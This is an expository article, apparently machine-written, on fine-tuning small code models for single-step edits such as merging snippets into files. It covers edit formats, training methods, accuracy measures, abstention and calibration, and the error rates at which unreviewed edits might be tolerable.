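# Fine-tuning code models on narrow tasks to automate single-step edits without human review

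## Single-step code edits and narrow fine-tuning

A code model is a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, whose training data includes a lot of source code. Programmers use code models to write new programs, but much of their work is changing existing ones. In *Can It Edit?*, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) expressed editing as a function, M(c, I) → c′, where the model M takes existing code c and an instruction I and returns the modified code c′.

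A single-step edit is one bounded change to existing code that the model produces in one output, with no further planning or exploration. Examples include merging a suggested snippet into a file, fixing one compile error, and carrying out one reviewer's comment. A person normally reads such an edit before it joins the shared code. Narrow fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on examples of one specific task, might make a model so reliable at one of these operations that nobody needs to read the result.

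Suppose a reviewer asks that orders of exactly 50 should ship free. In the edit below, the minus sign marks the line as it was before and the plus sign the line as it is after:

```
@@ -12,4 +12,4 @@
 def shipping_cost(order):
-    if order.total > 50:
+    if order.total >= 50:
         return 0
     return order.weight * RATE
```

An agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools, has more to do when it receives the complaint "customers say we overcharge for shipping". It has to search the codebase for the responsible function, decide what the policy should be, change the function and its tests, run the tests, and try again if they fail. It can go wrong at many more points than a model making a single-step edit, but it also has more chances to notice, since a failed test sends it back to its mistake. A single-step edit is checked only if something outside the model checks it.

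### How a model writes an edit

The model outputs text, and an ordinary program turns that text into a changed file. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes the old code C and the new code C′ and describes the change, and Patch applies that description to the old code, so that Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′. Three formats are in common use.

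The example above is a *unified diff*. Its header shows that the fragment starts at line 12 and runs for four lines, both before and after the change. Language models are bad at producing such numbers, and Cheng and colleagues found that the problem persists even when the input code has numbered lines. In their experiment, they switched off the usual check that the surrounding lines match, so nearly every patch applied, but a linter (a program that looks for faults in source code) found significant damage in the results.

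*Search-and-replace* doesn't use line numbers. The model writes a piece of the old code and its replacement, here `order.total > 50` and `order.total >= 50`. The old text must occur exactly once in the file; otherwise the patch fails and the file stays unchanged. For unattended use, this is much better than a change in the wrong place, because a program can detect the failure.

A model can also write out the *whole rewritten file*, so it doesn't have to specify where each edit goes. But it must then copy every unchanged line, and it could accidentally change any of them. *Cascaded Code Editing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a software update alters only about 15% of the source code on average, so most of the output is repetition. In *AiXapply*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) timed a large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on the same merging task in all three formats.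 It averaged 14 seconds with a unified diff, 28 with search-and-replace and 109 with the whole file, though accuracy rose in the same order.

The best format depends partly on the edit. In *No One-Size-Fits-All*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared editing strategies on 500 real tasks and found that none was best overall; results depended on the length of the code and the type and scope of the change. Products also combine formats. Microsoft's report *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model for its coding assistant that gives a line number but must also repeat at least one existing line as an anchor, which reduced off-by-one errors in preliminary experiments.

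### Training on one operation

Narrow fine-tuning needs examples that pair a situation with the right edit for it, and software development produces a great many of these. Maniatis and Tarlow (2023), in *Large sequence models for software development activities*, described how Google turns its own records into training data by putting every small activity in the same format: a state (the code file), an intent (such as a compiler error or a reviewer's comment) and an action (what the developer then did).

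Commits, the saved changes in a project's history, are the most accessible source of training data. Each one supplies the code before and after the change, and a message that can serve as the instruction. Many commits are unusable, however. Cassano and colleagues started with 56,025 Python commits that others had already filtered. They removed those that changed nothing, did not parse or contained words such as TODO that suggest unfinished work, which left 22,602.

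Build logs give a clearer signal. In *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*, Johnston and Tang (2024) paired the first broken snapshot of a developer's code and its error messages with the change that eventually made it build. Review history can be used similarly. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* describes a model that predicts the edit from the comment. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) instead created pairs by planting small bugs in correct programs, so they knew the right repair in advance.

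With the pairs in hand, the simplest method is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the given correct output. For an input x and a correct output y made of tokens (word fragments and symbols) y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which means making each correct token more probable given everything before it. The plain form of this loss counts every token alike. A wrong character in a comment and a wrong comparison sign can cost the same, though only one of them changes what the program does.

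Preference training uses comparisons instead of a single right answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which adjusts the model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate scoring model. Before preference training, Zhu and colleagues had their model attempt each repair eight times, kept the attempts that passed the tests, and marked the smallest change as preferred and the largest as rejected. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO saves work by generating no new answers during fine-tuning.

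*Reinforcement learning* (RL) does generate fresh answers. The model produces several outputs for one input, something scores them, and training shifts the model towards those that beat the group's average. Single-step edits suit this method unusually well because a program can often compute the score. Jiang and colleagues, whose task is merging a snippet into a file, used

reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × wrong lines inside the edited region − 0.35 × changed lines outside it).

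One wrong line inside the target region reduces the reward to 0.75, one stray change outside it reduces the reward to 0.65, and three stray changes reduce it to zero. The formula reflects a judgement that changes outside the target region are worse than an imperfect edit within it. When correctness is harder to compute, a second model can grade the edits. The Copilot team did this because there is seldom a single right answer to what a developer will want to change next.

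All of these methods can update either every weight in the model or only a small addition to it. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices, called an adapter, beside each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A company can then keep one base model and a separate set of small adapters for each operation. Zhu and colleagues found that rank-64 adapters nearly matched full training on their repair task, and concluded that the model was learning to prefer small edits more than it was learning a new skill.

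### The hypothesis, and what might defeat it

A model that only merges snippets has less to get wrong than one with a broader task, because it does not need to work out what the programmer wants or how to organise the program. It only has to find the right place, insert the new code and leave the rest unchanged. The hypothesis under test is that training on this one operation may reduce errors so far that a person reviewing each edit would catch almost nothing.

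There is good evidence that fine-tuning a code model on a narrow task can help automate single-step edits. Wang and colleagues gave whole editing tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a fairly small open model, and it solved 8.9% of them within two attempts, compared with 67.6% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They then narrowed the job to applying a sketch that a large model had already written. Fine-tuning on this task alone raised exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference, by an average of 40.9 points on their benchmark. Claiming that such edits need no human review goes much further. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, argues that small models are powerful enough for the repetitive calls that agents make, but a model can be good enough for a system that catches its mistakes and still be far from good enough to use without review. How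 good it must be depends on how many edits it makes and how much damage a bad one does.

The opposing view is that training teaches a model the examples and not the rule behind them. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested this with a card game in which the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the text version of the game, SFT lowered success under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. On a navigation task with changed direction words, SFT lowered per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%.

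After SFT, Zhu and colleagues' model repaired 93.2% of bugs of the kinds it had trained on, but only 45.8% of bugs of twenty other kinds. With RL, it repaired 80.2% and 78.2%, respectively. Testing only on familiar kinds of bugs would therefore favor the SFT model and greatly overestimate how well it repairs unfamiliar ones.

The collapse to 45.8% looks like a consequence of thin and uniform data rather than of SFT itself. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out that such comparisons tend to give SFT far less data. In their setting, RL learned from eight attempts at each problem and SFT from one correct answer. When they matched the number of attempts, SFT generalised about as well as RL, and with a well-chosen mixture of sources it did better. They trained on mathematics problems, not code edits, but one result from Zhu and colleagues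 points the same way. A variant of SFT that used up to three of the model's own successful repairs per bug, instead of the one planted answer, reached 78.0% on the unfamiliar kinds, though its repairs were bulkier than those from RL. A team can fix thin and uniform data if it knows which kinds of case are missing, but that is hard to know.

Narrowness can also cause errors. Copilot's earlier system called a completion model first, which could only continue what the developer had typed. In one example, the developer has typed "Fa" as a class name, and the completion model extends it to "FastingPenguin". This is a reasonable continuation, but the typed text needed correcting. The newer model, which can also rewrite existing text, changes "Fa" to "Fish", which fits the code below. A system of narrow models still needs a way to decide which operation to perform, if any.

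### Three modes of use

In the first mode, the model suggests edits and a person accepts or rejects each one. Copilot's inline edits work this way, and so does the merging model of Jiang and colleagues, whose result appears in the editor as a diff for the user to inspect. Bad suggestions take up some of the user's attention, so Copilot's model can also return an empty answer, meaning no edit. Its developers found that leniency towards abstention in ambiguous training examples produced models that did better with users. Figures from this mode are weaker evidence of correctness than they seem, because they can improve without any change to the model. The Copilot team cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4% just by not showing ignored suggestions again.

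In the second mode, automatic checks discard some edits and people review the rest. Google's build repair is similar but adds a human step. Filters remove fixes that look unsafe or poor, the developer previews and accepts a fix, and the change then goes through the usual tests and code review. Johnston and Tang found no detectable increase in rollbacks among changes written with the tool's help. This is reassuring about the process as a whole, but it doesn't show how the fixes would have fared without the developer and the code reviewer checking them.

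In the third mode, unreviewed operation, edits enter the shared codebase without a person reading them first. The model's errors must then be rare enough to tolerate, or a program must catch them.

Agents make the distinction between reviewed and unreviewed edits slightly less clear. *SWE-Edit* (2026) describes a general agent that hands its file changes to a small editor model, trained with RL on examples from pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Nobody reads the individual edits as they are made, but the agent can detect a failed edit, and a person may still read the finished change. The process runs without human review only if the finished change is also accepted unread.

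### Why anyone still trains specialised models

By late 2026, general agents finish long software tasks by themselves. Developers give mostly practical reasons for a company to still use a model that does one small task.

Speed is the clearest advantage of a narrowly fine-tuned model. An inline suggestion has to arrive while the developer is still typing. Merging a snippet is less urgent, but Jiang and colleagues report that in their company's editor the large model took 50 seconds on average for this step, in an editing workflow of about 240 seconds. Their specialised model, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), takes 1.89 seconds.

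Moving work to a small model can cut costs, but the savings are easy to overstate. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can be 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. That ratio applies only to the work the small model takes over. When Wang and colleagues left the planning to DeepSeek-R1 and gave a small model the merging, total cost fell by 19% and running time by 13%.

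Privacy can be a reason to use a small model when code must stay on an organisation's own machines. *Antares* (2026) presents small models for finding security flaws, not editing code, and gives fully local operation on closed networks as one reason for their size. A company with enough hardware could also run a large open model locally, so privacy favours small models mainly when cost also matters.

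Internal libraries and house rules are another case, because no public model has been trained on them. The nearest evidence comes from FORM, a specialised language for symbolic calculation. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 4,633 verified examples, beat one with 756 billion by more than 20 percentage points. The larger model had not been trained on FORM and had only a short description of the syntax to work from. That is similar to giving a model an unfamiliar in-house library and a page of notes. A current agent can open the codebase and read hundreds of examples before writing any code, so the comparison represents it poorly. The study also left out the leading commercial models because of their cost.

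## How reliable an edit must be to go unreviewed

The supervised model that Jiang and colleagues trained to merge snippets produced the right file in 94.4% of their test cases. At 1,000 merges a day, it would produce about 56 wrong files daily. That error rate is tolerable if a developer reviews every diff, but without review, all 56 files enter the codebase unless a program blocks them or the model abstains. The acceptable number of errors depends partly on how they are counted, because common measures of a correct edit give widely different results.

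### What each measure counts

*Exact match* rejects every valid alternative to the reference edit. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, had 14 open models fix security flaws in JavaScript and TypeScript. Only 3.7% to 12.0% of the fixes matched the reference, but 40.2% to 72.9% cleared the warning from a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it) without triggering a new one. The two measures also ranked the models very differently, with the best model on exact match coming second to last on the analyser's checks and the worst coming third. But a fix can clear a warning by deleting the feature that caused it, so the true success rates probably lie between the two measures.

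*Equivalence accuracy* ignores harmless formatting differences when comparing an edit with the expected result. Jiang and colleagues split code into tokens, drop the white space and compare the sequences; for formats such as JSON, they parse both files and compare the contents. They warn that this can hide meaningful changes. In Python, for example, indentation decides which lines belong to a loop, so a comparison without white space could miss a line that has moved out of the loop. An edit can also fail even if it behaves identically to the expected one, because its code is written differently.

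Some developers instead use a second model to judge the edits. Zed (2025), which makes a code editor, gave up strict comparison for its edit-prediction model and had a larger model check each edit against a plain-English requirement, such as that a sorting function must call itself on both sides of the pivot. The judge can also make mistakes, so developers have to measure its error rate.

*Pass@1* is the share of tasks whose first output passes the tests. Correct edits count however they are written, but so do wrong edits whose errors the tests don't cover. In the free-shipping example, the correct `>= 50`, the original `> 50` and a mistaken `> 45` would all pass a test suite that only checks orders of 20 and 80. Pass@1 also doesn't measure *over-editing*, changing more code than the task requires.

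Success rates look better when a bug counts as fixed if any of several attempts succeeds. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) ran a Google repair agent on 174 bugs that people had reported. A single attempt succeeded 11% of the time on average, but the agent fixed 27% of the bugs at least once in 20 attempts. An unattended tool gains little from the extra attempts unless something can pick out the successful one.

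A system that can decline cases should be measured by both *precision*, the share of its proposed edits that are correct, and *coverage*, the share of all cases in which it proposes an edit. Cambronero and colleagues used a model to filter out bugs that the agent seemed unlikely to fix, based on the bug reports. This left 39 of the 174 bugs, with a success rate of about 21%. Adding a second filter on the finished patches could raise the rate to 53%, but this left only 12 bugs, or 7% coverage, and nearly half the patches were still wrong. These were long, multi-step repairs, so the success rate before filtering was much lower than for single-step edits. Google's target of 50% precision for its review-comment edits makes sense only because a developer reads them.

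*Acceptance rate* is the share of suggested edits that developers apply. It depends on both the model and the developers' filtering. Developers may accept a wrong edit without noticing, or reject a good one because they had something else in mind. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code.

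*Rollback rate*, the share of changes that developers later undo, at least reflects what happens after an edit is merged, but it misses errors that nobody notices and errors that someone fixes with a further change. Small increases also take a lot of data to detect. If developers normally roll back 1% of changes, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1% requires about 160,000 changes made with the tool and as many without it. Johnston and Tang found no detectable increase at Google, which is therefore stronger evidence against a large rise than against a small one.

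### Showing that errors are rare

Any of these rates comes from a sample. For a measured accuracy p on n test cases, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model scores 94.4% on a test set of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from 91.2% to 97.6%, or between 24 and 88 wrong edits per thousand. With a test set of 1,600, it narrows to between 93.3% and 95.5%, or 45 to 67 wrong edits. Jiang and colleagues tested on 1,637 files, but only 200 each were in Java and JavaScript. Their supervised model scored 93.0% on Java and 96.5% on JavaScript, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They also had testers assess 100 merges from real development work by the version trained with RL. The testers judged 91 acceptable, which is compatible with a true rate of about 85% to 97%.

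When a test has no failures, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. The *rule of three* covers this case. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n correct edits in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives roughly n = 3/e. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 edits with no failures, or about 4,750 with one. The supervised merging model got all 50 of its Dockerfiles (scripts that set up a software environment) right, but by the same rule its error rate could still be as high as 6%.

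Both calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble future work. Three thousand edits from one large renaming job could all be the same easy edit. Changing the model or applying it to a new kind of code also weakens the earlier evidence. A team that updates its model every month may never collect enough edits to make a claim about the current version.

### What an automatic check adds

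A compiler or test suite can raise the reliability of the edits that get through without any improvement in the model. Let p be the share of the model's edits that are correct. Suppose the check passes a share a of the correct edits and a share b of the wrong ones. Then the share correct among those that pass is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a model makes 1,000 edits and 940 are correct. A check that passes 99% of correct edits and 10% of wrong ones lets through about 931 of the correct edits and 6 of the 60 wrong ones, so 99.4% of the edits that pass are correct. The check also blocks about 9 correct edits, which someone must then deal with or abandon.

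The result depends heavily on b:

| Share of wrong edits that pass (b) | Wrong edits let through, per 1,000 made | Share correct among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 96.9% |
| 20% | 12 | 98.7% |
| 10% | 6 | 99.4% |
| 5% | 3 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 99.9% |

The result depends much less on a. If a stricter check blocked a fifth of the correct edits, with b still at 10%, the result would be 99.2%. The project would lose many correct edits, but the codebase wouldn't get much worse.

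The share of wrong edits that pass the checks, b, is harder to measure. It has to be measured on the mistakes this model makes on this code, and tests often miss errors. A compiler will catch a function pasted into the middle of another one, but not a wrong comparison sign. A team can multiply the rates for two checks only if their misses are unrelated. If each check passes 10% of wrong edits, only 1% get past both when the misses are unrelated, but close to 10% do when both checks miss the same subtle errors.

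Using the check as a training reward can also make it useless as a filter. Suppose training eliminates the 54 errors that the check would have caught and none of the 6 that it misses. The model's accuracy rises from 94% to 99.4%, but every remaining error passes the check, so b rises to 1. More edits now reach the codebase without review, but they are barely safer, because the edits that passed the check before training were already 99.4% correct.

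### Letting the model abstain

A model can also *abstain*, or produce no edit, when its edit is likely to be wrong. The best-documented commercial example is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the Cursor team trained Tab itself to abstain more often. In 2022, Copilot used an older approach, in which a separate small model scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

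In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward therefore learns to suggest an edit when acceptance is at least that likely, without ever outputting a probability. The actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other places in the code.

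In September 2025, Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and users benefited mostly from having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss. This is a good result for an assistant, but it is little evidence of whether the accepted edits were correct.

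The same design could in principle aim for 99.9%, with a reward of 0.001 for a right edit and −0.999 for a wrong one. But the method needs fresh feedback on the current model's behaviour. Cursor gets this from a system that handles over 400 million requests a day. It takes Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next step. If edits go unreviewed, nobody accepts or rejects them, so the feedback would have to come from somewhere else.

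The more common approach is to give each edit a confidence score and apply only those above a threshold. The scores are *calibrated* if edits are correct as often as their confidence implies, so that, for example, nine in ten edits with a confidence of 90% are correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*, for which they sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Another measure, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

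Good calibration isn't enough for deciding when a model should abstain. Gros and Devanbu (2025) point out in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* that a model that gives the same average confidence to every output can have a calibration error of zero. A merging model that gave every file 94% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help find the 56 bad ones.

The scores must also rank correct edits above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing gives 0.5. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write solutions to 1,055 Python problems. For each solution, they drew ten more from the same model and had another model judge whether these did the same thing. The degree of agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC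 of 0.83 to 0.87. Measures based only on token probabilities take much less computation, but none scored above 0.80.

That is useful, but by a rough calculation it falls far short of what unreviewed edits need. Suppose 94% of edits are correct, and the scores of correct and wrong edits follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.86, a threshold that rejects half the correct edits raises precision to 99.2%. Reaching 99.9% means rejecting about 95% of the correct edits.

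Real confidence scores may perform worse at the confident end than bell curves suggest. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 13 uncertainty signals on seven code models that had to spot defects and vulnerabilities. Confident mistakes remained, and the benefit of rejecting more cases levelled off and became unstable when few were left. Standard recalibration often improved the calibration scores without making the accept-or-defer decisions reliably better. This is expected, because methods such as Platt scaling normally apply the same increasing function to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. These were classification tasks, but *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) had found similar problems with generated code: few of 16 uncertainty measures could directly support abstention, and answering the most confident 80% of cases gave just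 over 70% accuracy on a set of short Python tasks. The models there were fairly small, but a stronger model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 general questions to 15 models, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Most of an edit's output is copied or obvious, so a high average token probability can hide an uncertain token. If 30 tokens of a 31-token edit have a probability of 0.999 and the comparison sign has 0.55, the average is still 0.985. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in all 14 models, and the lowest token probability separated right from wrong edits much better than the average did. On ordinary bug fixes, rescaling that lowest probability reduced the calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.07. On edits that carry out a reviewer's comment, the error was still 0.13 or more for most models, and the average ranked edits better.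 A token can have a low probability because there are several good ways to write the edit or because the model is about to make a mistake. Rescaling separately for different groups of similar cases helped somewhat.

*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also offers a statistical guarantee. Its method has the model write 64 programs and 64 tests for each task, groups the programs by their outputs, and abstains if no group is large enough. It sets the size threshold using tasks with known answers. With 90% confidence, the average risk on accepted tasks then stays below a chosen limit, provided that new tasks come from the same distribution. On one benchmark, the method met the limit by refusing 30% of tasks, whereas a score based on token probabilities had to refuse over 80%. But the limit was a 20% chance that three attempts would all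 fail. The researchers set the threshold using 60% of the benchmark's nearly 1,000 problems. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a sample of that size could not have certified an error rate below about 0.4%, even if the model had solved every problem.

### Why running the model again doesn't settle it

A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce both good and bad edits. Setting the *temperature* to zero makes it choose the most probable token every time. Zed describes this, along with a fixed random seed where the provider allows it, as a way to reduce the variation. These settings make failures easier to reproduce, but if the most probable edit is wrong, the model will keep producing it. A different variable name or an extra comment in the file may still change the answer.

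Running the model several times and taking the most common edit works well if its errors are random, but often they aren't. If every attempt by Google's repair agent had the same independent 11% chance of success, 20 attempts should have fixed about 91% of the bugs at least once. They fixed only 27%, because success depended mostly on the bug. When a model usually gets a case wrong, voting will tend to produce the wrong edit. Repeated runs also add less evidence of reliability than new cases do. Ten runs on each of 300 cases don't count as 3,000 independent trials for the rule of three, because they cover only 300 situations.

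### How many errors are tolerable

No single error rate is low enough for every edit, but a simple comparison with human review shows what it depends on. Suppose a review takes r minutes and catches a share k of wrong edits, and a wrong edit that gets through costs c minutes of work or the equivalent in damage. At an error rate e, review saves k × c × e minutes per edit on average. Skipping it pays off when

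e < r / (k × c).

If a review takes two minutes and catches 60% of errors, and an error wastes half an hour, skipping review saves time as long as the error rate is below about 11%. If an error wastes ten hours, the limit is about 0.56%, so the 99.4% in the earlier example falls just short. At 100 hours, the limit is about 0.06%. These inputs are illustrative, and c is an average that a few errors can dominate if they waste far more time than the rest.

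The harm a mistake does depends as much on how visible it is as on how serious it is. When an edit breaks the build, developers notice within minutes and can undo it before anyone else depends on it. A wrong threshold for free shipping might go unnoticed for months and lose a little money on every order. Some damage also remains after the edit is reverted. If a faulty clean-up script deletes customer records, reverting the script won't bring them back. An edit to a log message and an edit to that script may be equally easy for the model, but they need very different error rates, so it makes sense to set the limit by the kind of code as well as the kind of edit.

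Silent failures also distort the estimate of e. If nobody reads the edits and mistakes rarely surface, few errors will be recorded whether or not the edits are right. A team can correct for this by having people read a random sample of the unreviewed edits. To support a claim of fewer than one error in a thousand, they would have to read about 3,000 edits and find no errors.

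## Merging a snippet into a file

Merging is the operation most likely to meet such a strict limit, because almost every case has one right answer. The model receives a file and a snippet showing the changed part, and must output the whole file with the change made and everything else left as it was. Something else, usually a larger model, has already determined what the new code should be.

Take this short file:

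```
RATE = 0.4

def tax(order):
    return order.total * 0.2

def shipping_cost(order):
    if order.total > 50:
        return 0
    return order.weight * RATE

def label(order):
    return order.name.upper()
```

A large model that has to make orders of exactly 50 ship free might answer with the snippet below, in which the placeholder comments stand for code that stays the same:

```
# ... existing code ...
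def shipping_cost(order):
    if order.total >= 50:
        return 0
# ... existing code ...
```

Jiang and colleagues divide the job into three steps. *Matching* finds the part of the file that the snippet refers to. In this example, the line `def shipping_cost(order):` identifies that part because it occurs only once. *Merging* replaces the old lines with the snippet's lines. *Expansion* replaces each placeholder with the exact code it stands for, so the bottom placeholder becomes the last line of `shipping_cost` and the whole of `label`. The finished file differs from the original by one character. If the snippet could belong in two places, the model should decline to edit.

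Snippets are riskier than this example suggests because the large model can delete code by leaving it out. If it accidentally omitted the bottom placeholder and went straight on to `def label(order):`, the snippet would mean deleting `return order.weight * RATE` under these rules, and small orders would have no shipping price. The final code would be wrong even if the snippet were merged perfectly.

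### From rules to fast-apply models

Microsoft first tried merging suggestions with an ordinary program. According to the company's *Smarter AI Edits in Visual Studio Copilot* (2025), the program used string matching and pattern recognition to work out where a suggestion belonged, and it succeeded only about half the time. It could fail because the file had changed since the suggestion was made or because the suggestion lacked a bracket. Microsoft then switched to a model that writes an ideal version of the file, which a program compares with the real one to find the edits.

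In May 2024 the code editor Cursor announced a specialised model for merging snippets into files, in a post called "Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second". Cursor later took the post down, but Bind AI's *How Cursor AI Implemented Instant Apply* summarises it. For difficult edits, a strong general model planned the change in a chat window and a second model applied it. Cursor made the second model by fine-tuning Llama 3 70B, an open model, partly on examples generated by GPT-4. It tested the result on 450 edits to files of under 400 lines, with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 Turbo and almost matched Claude 3 Opus, both now long out of date. Cursor had the model rewrite the whole file instead of writing a diff, because models handled line numbers badly and had probably seen far more ordinary code than diffs in training.

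### Why copying is fast

A language model normally needs one pass through its whole network for each token. *Speculative decoding* reduces the number of passes. A method that needs little compute proposes several tokens, and the model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own, and repeats the process from there. Fireworks AI, which ran Cursor's model, accepted only proposed tokens that matched the model's own most probable output, so a wrong proposal wastes time but doesn't change the text.

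The guesses often come from a smaller model, but in a merge the original file is an excellent guess. In the shipping example, one pass could confirm everything through `if order.total`, after which the model writes `>=` where the old file has `>`. Copying can then resume. The new code can also be copied from the snippet.

*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a study of code repair, relates the speed to the size of the edit. If D is roughly the share of tokens that change and the method guesses K tokens at a time, the speed is proportional to

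(1 − (1 − D)ᴷ⁺¹) / D.

This is the average number of tokens per pass if each guess has an independent chance D of being wrong. With K at 128, the model produces about 73 tokens per pass when 1% of the file changes, 20 when 5% changes and fewer than 7 when 15% changes. Real changes tend to cluster in a few places, which leaves longer unchanged stretches to copy than independent errors would.

Jiang and colleagues' model took an average of 28.8 seconds per file on 165 of their test cases without speculative decoding. They then added a program that searched the input for the most recently generated tokens and proposed whatever followed them there. After tuning, this cut the average to 1.06 seconds, at about 2,700 tokens per second.

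A looser check can make editing faster still, but it may change the output. *Reuse or Generate?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to 13 times with a method that, where the large model is unsure, accepts a guess that is among that model's top few candidates. The researchers found that quality held up on their benchmarks, but anyone who measured a model's error rate with the strict check would have to measure it again with the loose one.

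### How aiXapply was trained

The most thoroughly documented merging model is aiXapply, which Jiang and colleagues developed at the company aiXcoder and Peking University. They started with 57.7 million commits from CommitPack, a public collection. They used simple rules to keep commits that made a small, local change to a single file, and sampled to balance the programming languages, which left 24,460 candidates.

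A language model then described each change in words and, from that description and the old file, wrote both the snippet and the merged file. Because a model wrote the reference answer, it can differ from what the developer committed. To catch bad references, the researchers had a model compare each snippet with the actual differences between the old and new files. It rejected 2,960 examples in which the snippet didn't account for every change or implied changes that weren't there. Three large models then each attempted every remaining merge twice, and the researchers dropped the 516 examples on which at least five of the six attempts failed. Of the remaining 20,984 examples, 19,347 were used for training and 1,637 for testing.

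The team trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The SFT version learned to reproduce every token of the merged file. Most of those tokens are unchanged, so the model was mostly trained to copy.

The RL version made eight attempts at each merge and learned from how their scores compared. The simplest score is

r = 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference, and 0 otherwise.

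When all eight attempts are wrong, they all score zero, so the model learns nothing about which was closest. The released version therefore used the graded reward, which penalises changes outside the target region more heavily. This gives a nearly correct edit a higher score than a messier one, but a file with three stray changes and a file that has lost half its functions both still score zero.

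### Results on familiar and unfamiliar merges

On the 1,637 test cases, equivalence accuracy rose from 65.1% for the untrained model to 94.4% with SFT and 93.8% with RL. The best large general model in the comparison, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 94.8% with about a hundred times as many parameters. GLM-5 scored 92.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 91.6%. All three large models are open, so the test doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would have done.

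An earlier specialised model, Kortix's *FastApply-7B-v1.0*, scored only 62.0%, less than the untrained Qwen model. This may be partly because Kortix trained its model on prompts with particular tags around the file and the snippet, whereas Jiang and colleagues tested every model with a single layout of their own.

Companies that sell or release merging models claim higher figures. Morph's *Fast Apply* (2026) advertises 98% accuracy for its 7-billion-parameter model, which is hard to interpret without the test cases and the rule for counting a merge as correct. Osmosis, another developer, reports that its 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged a reward of 0.980 on 10,000 commits, compared with 0.933 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The reward is 1 for an exact match including white space, 0.2 if only blank lines differ, and 0 otherwise, so between 97.6% and 98.0% of the merges were exact. But the commits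 came from the same collection as the training data, and Osmosis ran the test itself. Even if both models are 98% accurate, each would get 20 files wrong per thousand.

Jiang and colleagues also tested aiXapply on merges unlike those in its training data. The table gives the percentage correct:

| Test | Untrained Qwen3-4B | SFT | RL | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test (1,637 files) | 65.1 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
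| Four languages absent from training (647) | 64.0 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Part of a file instead of the whole | 52.7 | 90.0 | 88.1 | 85.0 |
| Inputs over 32,000 tokens (51) | 23.5 | 84.3 | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Diff-XYZ: unified diff instead of a snippet (1,000) | 59.6 | 47.9 | 66.4 | not tested |

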